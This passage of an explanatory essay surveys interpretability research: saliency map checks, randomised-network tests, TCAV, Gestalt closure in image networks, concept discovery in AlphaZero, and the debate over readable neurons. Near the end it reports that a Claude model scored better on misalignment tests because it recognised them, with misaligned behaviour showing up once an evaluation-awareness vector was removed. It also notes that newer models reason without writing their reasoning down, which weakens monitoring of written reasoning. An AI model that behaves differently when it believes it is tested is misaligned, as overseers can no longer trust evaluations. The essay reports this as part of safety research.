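They propose deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times. To find out whether a feature matters near $x$, the user changes it at random within the chosen range and checks whether the output changes. If the output can't change faster than the input, their formula implies that five runs would give about a 92% chance of detecting a model whose output shifts by 1% when a single feature changes by 5%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, and they estimate roughly 20,000 for a watermark of ten pixels. That is feasible, but a whole photograph would need far too many runs,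 so the user still has to start by suspecting particular features.

In the 2023 talk, Kim said that saliency maps can still be useful when the method fits the goal, for example to generate hypotheses in a low-risk, exploratory setting. That seems a fair limit, since a bad hypothesis does little harm if someone tests it afterwards. Another good reason to use the maps would be a controlled trial in which people did their actual task better with them, even if the maps failed to explain the network. Kim complained that researchers, including her, had built methods for years without a measurable goal, so they couldn't tell that they were getting no closer to one.

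### Dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and found "activity" related to the people's emotions. They had tested so many small regions of the brain that some seemed to respond by chance, and they hadn't applied the standard correction for this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" to mean any explanation that a method produces from a system known to contain nothing to explain.

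The paper collects cases well beyond saliency maps. Some involve sparse autoencoders and probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information from a network's activations. Others involve methods from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal parts and their interactions.

The proposed safeguard turns the 2018 check into a statistical test. Researchers apply the same method to the trained network and to $B$ randomised copies of it, and count how many copies score at least as well. The p-value is that count plus one, divided by $B + 1$. With 20 copies, none of which matches the trained network, it is 1/21, or just under 0.05. (TCAV's own significance test uses a single network, so it doesn't cover this.)

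The test changed the result of a standard experiment. Probes on every layer of BERT, a language model, could distinguish positive from negative film reviews much better than guessing. But when the researchers ran the same probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT, no layer of the trained model did significantly better than the copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did. Much of the information is already in the words, and some of it remains after passing through random layers, so a probe's success doesn't show that the network learned to compute it.

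Random copies can't solve the deeper problem that several explanations may fit equally well. Imagine a network with two internal units, A and B, that each copy an input of 0 or 1. The output is 1 if either unit is 1. Switching off either unit doesn't change the output, so the other one seems to explain everything. To test whether A is the whole explanation, a researcher has to set A to 0 while leaving B running. If it were, the output would drop to 0, but it still follows the input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends that researchers report every explanation their evidence allows. Like Kim, it makes an exception for exploratory work.

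### Networks as organisms

In *Been Kim*, an essay written as 2023 approached, Kim compared interpretability to drug development. Drug makers rely on trial and error, but they also draw on biology and genetics. Builders of explanation tools have mostly relied on intuition, guessing, for instance, that people would understand a weight for each patch of an image more easily than one for each pixel. Kim calls the models "our complex aliens" and wants a science to go with the engineering.

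Her example is a finding from the University of Tübingen that image networks respond more to texture than to shape. If a saliency map highlights an elephant's outline, a viewer would naturally conclude that the network uses the outline. Someone who knows about this bias would suspect that it uses the skin's texture instead, so knowing how such networks generally behave changes how a person interprets the map.

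Kim lists four ways to get this knowledge. Researchers can observe, for example by watching a group of AI agents from a distance to see what behaviour emerges. They can run controlled experiments by intervening in the system. They can perform "surgery", as in studies of the internals of AlphaZero. Because models are made of mathematics, researchers can also prove things about them, which is harder with animals. Her own critical work already uses two of these methods, since the planted faults are controlled experiments and the work on SHAP is theory.

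In *Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure*, Kim, Reif and colleagues (2019) applied the approach to a question from psychology. The Gestalt psychologists regarded people's tendency to complete a triangle from its corners as innate. Kim and her colleagues asked whether a network could acquire this tendency just by learning to classify photographs.

They made 992 simple pictures of three kinds: complete triangles, three corners that line up as a triangle, and three corners turned the wrong way. For each set of three they computed

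$$C = s(f(a), f(c)) - s(f(d), f(c))$$

where $f$ gives the activations of a late layer, $s$ is cosine similarity, and $a$, $c$ and $d$ are the aligned, complete and disordered pictures. If the aligned corners have a similarity of 0.9 to the complete triangle and the disordered ones 0.7, closure is 0.2. The researchers always rotated and shifted the complete triangle relative to the corners, so that overlapping pixels couldn't produce the result.

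To learn what closure should look like, they first trained one small network to group aligned corners with complete triangles, and another to tell black backgrounds from white. $C$ rose steadily in the first network as the corners' edges grew longer and the gaps shrank, but stayed flat in the second. Inception, trained on 1.2 million ordinary photographs rather than on triangles, also showed the rising pattern.

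The comparisons with other networks make the study convincing. The same network trained on white noise showed no closure, nor did one trained on photographs with shuffled pixels. An untrained network showed a weak effect, and so did one trained on real photographs with random labels, which it could memorise but not apply to new pictures. The effect was much stronger with true labels, which let a network generalise. AIhub's account of the keynote, in which machines fill in the triangle only after training to generalise, is therefore slightly too strong. Architecture also matters. Small networks without convolutional layers, which apply the same local detectors across the whole picture, showed no closure even when they classified equally well.

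*Evaluating CNNs on the Gestalt Principle of Closure* (2019), a separate test, also suggests that convolutional networks use closure when the task requires them to generalise. But similar activations don't show that a network uses the completed triangle in its decisions. Earlier work by Baker and colleagues found no sign that pixels along the missing edges affected a network's classifications, although they do affect people's. Kim and colleagues accept that difference and don't offer their network as a model of human vision.

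The kitchen game from the keynote is an experiment with human players that Das, Kim and Chernova published in 2023. They call the goal attached to each instruction a subgoal. Subgoals may have kept flawed advice useful by letting players repair it. A player who hears "chop onions" can only obey or ignore it, but one who hears "chop onions for the pasta sauce" can remember that the sauce needs tomatoes and chop those instead. This is a guess, but it would also explain why the flaws didn't matter when players had such advice only while learning. They could have learned how the meals fit together and no longer needed the instructions. Kim describes the finding as a result about training people for complex tasks. Unlike most of the saliency studies, the study judged explanations by how well people then did the task.

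## Whether people can understand what a network knows

Kim said in 2019 that people need to understand a model just well enough to use it safely, and she proposed doing this by checking that the model reflects useful human knowledge. Her example for Quanta Magazine was a doctor whose software looks for cancer in cell samples. It counts in the software's favour if it responds to fused glands, as the doctor would, but the doctor has found a fault if it responds to a bluish tint in some of the images. The doctor supplies both concepts, which Kim saw as a strength because experts in high-stakes fields often have a list of things they want to test.

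This only works for concepts that people already have. In the 2022 keynote, Kim turned to the ones they don't.

### Two overlapping spaces

Kim uses "representational space" to mean everything that a person or a machine can represent. She calls the human space H and the machine space M. The overlap, $M \cap H$, contains what both can represent, $H - M$ contains what only people can represent, and $M - H$ contains what only machines can represent.

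In the 2023 talk, Kim illustrated the gap with the Korean word *jeong*, a feeling between liking and loving that grows slowly and is never romantic. A foreigner would have to learn a lot about Korean culture to understand it fully. But people everywhere have families and want to survive. Machines don't share that, so Kim expects the gap between H and M to be wider than the gap between cultures.

Her standard example of something in $M - H$ is move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. According to AIhub, commentators called it a "very strange move", and it changed the course of the game. Kim says that Go players might be able to explain the move in retrospect, in pages of detail, but still don't know how to generalise it.

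One surprising move is weak evidence that a program has a concept, though. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) lists three possible sources of superhuman ability: computing power, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that people lack. A program that searches far enough ahead could find a brilliant move without representing any idea that a person could learn.

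TCAV can't settle whether people can understand what a network knows, because it needs examples of a concept, and people can't collect examples of a concept they don't have. At best, it finds concepts that people and the network share. A network could score high for stripes while relying mostly on something that has no name.

The language Kim proposed in the keynote is meant to enlarge the overlap. She doesn't expect it to resemble any human language, and thinks people will probably need several, since construction would need a different one from writing. It should reflect the nature of the machines and expand what people know. She rules out H and M ever becoming equal, since even two Koreans in the same room don't know all the same things. Some of M may be beyond human intelligence, and there isn't time to learn all the rest, so researchers have to choose which parts are worth learning.

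A listener at the 2023 talk asked what would stop people from reducing a difficult new concept to a simpler one, as they constantly do with p-values. Kim said she didn't have an answer and argued for studying people as much as machines. This is a hard problem for the whole proposal, because people who confidently misuse a new word may be worse off than before they had it.

### Human chess in a self-taught network

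Kim's best evidence on both parts of M comes from AlphaZero. It learned chess only by playing against itself, so if its network represents human ideas, it didn't copy them from human games.

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for such ideas. Kim and Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion, were among the researchers. They studied AlphaZero's neural network without its search procedure. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an expected result for the game, and the search procedure uses these outputs to explore how play might continue.

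Chess made concepts easy to define, because conventional engines already contain formulas for many of them. A simple concept is a function that equals 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. The researchers took others from Stockfish 8, a leading conventional engine, and wrote 116 of their own. They then drew positions from 100,000 human games and trained a linear probe for each concept, at each of the network's 20 main layers and at many points during training. For a concept with a numerical value, the probe is

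$$g(z_d) = w \cdot z_d + b$$

where $z_d$ is the list of activations at layer $d$, and training chooses $w$ and $b$ so that $g$ comes close to the concept's value. A penalty keeps most of the weights in $w$ at or near zero. The probe's accuracy on new positions measures how easily a linear formula can read the concept from that layer.

For many concepts, probe accuracy stayed low until about 32,000 training steps out of a million. After that it rose quickly through the early layers and levelled off around the tenth. Probes on the raw board and on the untrained network did much worse, so most of the information wasn't there from the start. The dead-salmon paper recommends these comparisons. The results still don't show that AlphaZero uses the concepts to choose moves, and McGrath and colleagues say that methods of this kind capture correlation, not causation.

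The match between AlphaZero and human chess is imperfect. Stockfish's measure of threats became easier to read from the network as AlphaZero improved, then harder as it improved further. In the 12 positions where the probe's overall score most exceeded Stockfish's in White's favor, White could capture Black's queen. This is probably because Stockfish's formula counted the queen as still on the board, while the network's activations already reflected its loss. AlphaZero also started out with different openings from those humans historically played, and it played a greater variety of moves.

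These mismatches show where a human concept stops fitting, but a probe for a human concept can't identify what has taken its place.

### Teaching grandmasters

Schut and colleagues, again including Kim, looked for that missing part. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge useful for a task, and represent each concept as a vector in AlphaZero's activations.

They first looked for signs that $M - H$ exists in chess. They ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network, and counted how many independent directions the activations covered for each set. In two late layers, the activations from AlphaZero's games covered more. The raw positions from grandmasters' games covered more directions than those from AlphaZero's, so the difference didn't come from AlphaZero's games having more varied positions. This is a rough measure, since an extra direction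 need not be an idea worth learning, but the researchers used it to decide where to search.

To find a concept, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred in its search with lines that it considered and rated lower. If the preferred line follows a plan, the idea behind the plan should be more strongly present along that line. So they looked for a vector $v$ that satisfies

$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \geq v \cdot z_t^{-}$$

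at every step $t$, where $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations in the preferred and the inferior line. For a plan that consists of avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality runs the other way. Each inferior line adds more constraints, and the method looks for a sparse vector that meets them all, to leave out irrelevant information. Nobody has to name the concept or supply examples of it.

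To find out which concept vectors could be used for teaching, the researchers picked positions from AlphaZero's games that closely matched each one. They trained a student network to copy AlphaZero's choices in some of these positions and tested it on others. Kim says they filtered out 96% of the concepts. They also checked whether each vector was new by trying to rebuild it from directions found in AlphaZero's games and then from those found in human games, and kept it only if AlphaZero's directions worked better. Lisa Schut, a former professional chess player, then went through the remaining concepts by hand.

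Four leading grandmasters, including current and former world champions, then chose moves in a set of positions, saw AlphaZero's moves for those positions, and finally chose moves in new positions that called for the same concepts. The researchers didn't explain AlphaZero's moves, which avoided the failures of explanation tools but left the players to work out the concepts themselves.

In one example, most players would keep attacking a weakened king with a rook. AlphaZero instead moved its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board, and this slow plan was the only one that kept its advantage. In another, it traded its queen, which players value at nine points, for a bishop and a knight worth six together. People normally do that for an immediate gain such as checkmate, but AlphaZero gained long-term control of the board and provoked weaknesses in Black's position, which one grandmaster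 called clever.

Schut and colleagues' results suggest that the grandmasters got better at finding moves that matched AlphaZero's. According to Kim, some players improved significantly, and those who trained on the queen exchange improved by 50%. There were also concepts that none of them learned. Kim finds the gains remarkable because coaches can spend months or years teaching players at this level one new thing.

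The result is promising, but the 50% figure rests on four people at most, which is very few. Players might also do better in the last phase because they have practiced this kind of puzzle or because the later positions are easier. Testing grandmasters on both sets without showing them AlphaZero's moves would show how much of the gain came from these factors. The score also measures agreement with AlphaZero, so a player could raise it just by learning to distrust the obvious move.

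The new concepts also seem close to human ones. Any strong player knows about sacrifices, control of the board and regrouping. Schut and colleagues observe that the discovered concepts often combine or apply familiar ideas in ways that depart from traditional principles. The new and useful part is knowing when to apply them. But the researchers selected concepts for teachability and then taught them to some of the best players in the world. Their success shows that people can learn part of $M - H$ in chess, but it doesn't show how large that part is.

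Chess was an unusually good place to try this. In other fields, Kim says, it is hard to know whether a machine is superhuman, whom to teach, and how to check that they have learned something new. In chess, all three problems can be solved with ratings and puzzles. Good doctors disagree, so a medical version would first need some other way to tell a valuable new concept from a mistake.

### New words

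The grandmasters learned the concepts without having names for them. Schut and colleagues found the concepts hard to label without oversimplifying them, and described the queen retreat only roughly, as moving pieces dynamically across the whole board. They expect that other fields may need new language.

In their 2025 position paper, Hewitt and colleagues argue that understanding AI requires neologisms, new words for precise concepts. Some would stand for human concepts that people want to teach machines, and others for machine concepts that people need to learn. A good neologism has to be general enough to reuse in other contexts but detailed enough to convey something precise.

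They introduced one new word that controls the length of a language model's responses and another that makes them more varied. Both are useful, but people already understand length and variety. The demonstrations show that a new word can give people more control over a model, which is the easier part of the proposal. If people learned something from a new word that only the model had represented, that would be much stronger evidence for the harder part, that new words can help people understand what a model knows.

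### Predicting, explaining and learning

"Understanding a network" can mean being able to predict its behaviour, explain the mechanism that produces it, or use the concepts it has learned. Having one of these abilities doesn't guarantee the others. Anyone with a copy of AlphaZero can predict its next move by running it. An engineer might trace that move through every layer and still play chess badly. A grandmaster can pick up the idea behind the queen exchange without knowing how the network works.

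In Kim's chainsaw example, the user only needs to be able to predict when the tool is dangerous, while the goal of her work with grandmasters is to learn concepts. Mechanistic interpretability researchers have mostly tried to explain networks, and two of the largest groups in the field have recently set less ambitious goals.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly. Near-complete reverse-engineering felt "far out of reach" to the team, although they did not rule out that it would work with more time and investment. They regretted spending much of 2024 improving technical scores for sparse autoencoders without knowing what those scores meant for any real task. They did test a practical prediction, that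 classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features would handle unfamiliar data better, and found it mostly false. Kim had made a similar complaint in 2023, when she told researchers, "If your method is an answer, what's the question?"

Their example of the new approach comes from Anthropic. Before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests fell to 0%, largely because it had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a vector for "this is an evaluation" from its activations, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time. According to the summary of a talk by Nanda (2025), *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, this simple steering worked better than complex methods. The vector is closely related to the concept vectors in TCAV. Researchers repaired the broken test using a concept that people could name, without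 needing a full account of the model.

One reader of the DeepMind post objected that planning research around its expected impact discourages the curiosity behind major discoveries, and that neither Newton nor Darwin could have predicted how their theories would change the world. This is a fair defence of basic research and fits Kim's case for studying networks as scientific objects. But it doesn't bring full reverse-engineering any closer, and the DeepMind team still allows exploratory projects as long as something keeps them grounded.

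Anthropic's interpretability team has since made a similar change. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on 3 December, describes the team's former main aim as fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. The team now concentrates more on work likely to help with safety within 18 months, alongside research that describes models at other levels of abstraction. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so reading a model's written reasoning may catch fewer problems, and someone has to inspect the activations. Anthropic also wants to find out why its models have misbehaved in real incidents. That requires explaining particular actions, which is a smaller job than explaining the whole network.

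### Are neurons readable after all?

While those teams were stepping back from complete explanation, researchers at the AI company Goodfire argued that it might be easier than expected. The dispute is about neurons, the individual units of a network. Many appear to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts in the same neurons. If so, researchers have to separate the concepts before they can interpret the network, which is the purpose of sparse autoencoders.

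In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that the field misread its main evidence. Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, one of the networks on which Kim and colleagues first tested TCAV. The network's most famous polysemantic neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both, according to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). After he made ordinary improvements to the network's architecture, he found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before.

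In a language model, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its triggers were unrelated. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative values as two "poles", and estimates that about 90% of poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. He calls this a working hypothesis from preliminary audits, and notes that the figure depends on what counts as a single thing.

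Reactions to the essay were divided. According to Newsroom America's summary, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. His figure doesn't directly contradict Cammarata's, because a neuron can have a clear function even if nobody knows how millions of neurons work together to produce an answer.

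In November, Goodfire published measurements that weakened the charge that it was a hunch. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a language model that uses only some of its parts for each piece of text. (One of them, Thomas McGrath, had also worked on both AlphaZero studies.) When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those parts, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of what neurons do, and another model could use a description to distinguish text that activates a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

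Distinguishing the passages that activate a neuron from random text is an easy test of a description. If a neuron responds to Colorado, almost any description that mentions the state will do well. A harder test used descriptions to simulate a neuron's strong activations word by word. Replacing the real values with the simulated ones repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. This is good evidence that the descriptions capture much of what the neurons do when they are most active. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

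Support also came from outside Goodfire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, part of an Anthropic fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and when it is about the Gospel writer, although the two subjects look unrelated. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Making a model get a fact wrong still usually required changing many neurons.

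That is a problem of quantity, and it may grow with the model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a pseudonymous post that has had little scrutiny, inneratom-ai tested 23 open models with the same 2.9% limit on the rise in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each word or word fragment, and in the Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. Even if each neuron were perfectly readable, the explanation of a single word could be too long for a person to follow.

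If short descriptions in plain English fit most neurons, existing words can describe more of what a network knows than Hewitt and colleagues suggest. Their argument could still hold for the plans and judgements that many neurons produce together, such as AlphaZero's queen retreat. A list of what each neuron responds to might not help a grandmaster find that retreat, because the pieces and principles were already familiar and the hard part was knowing when to abandon the attack.
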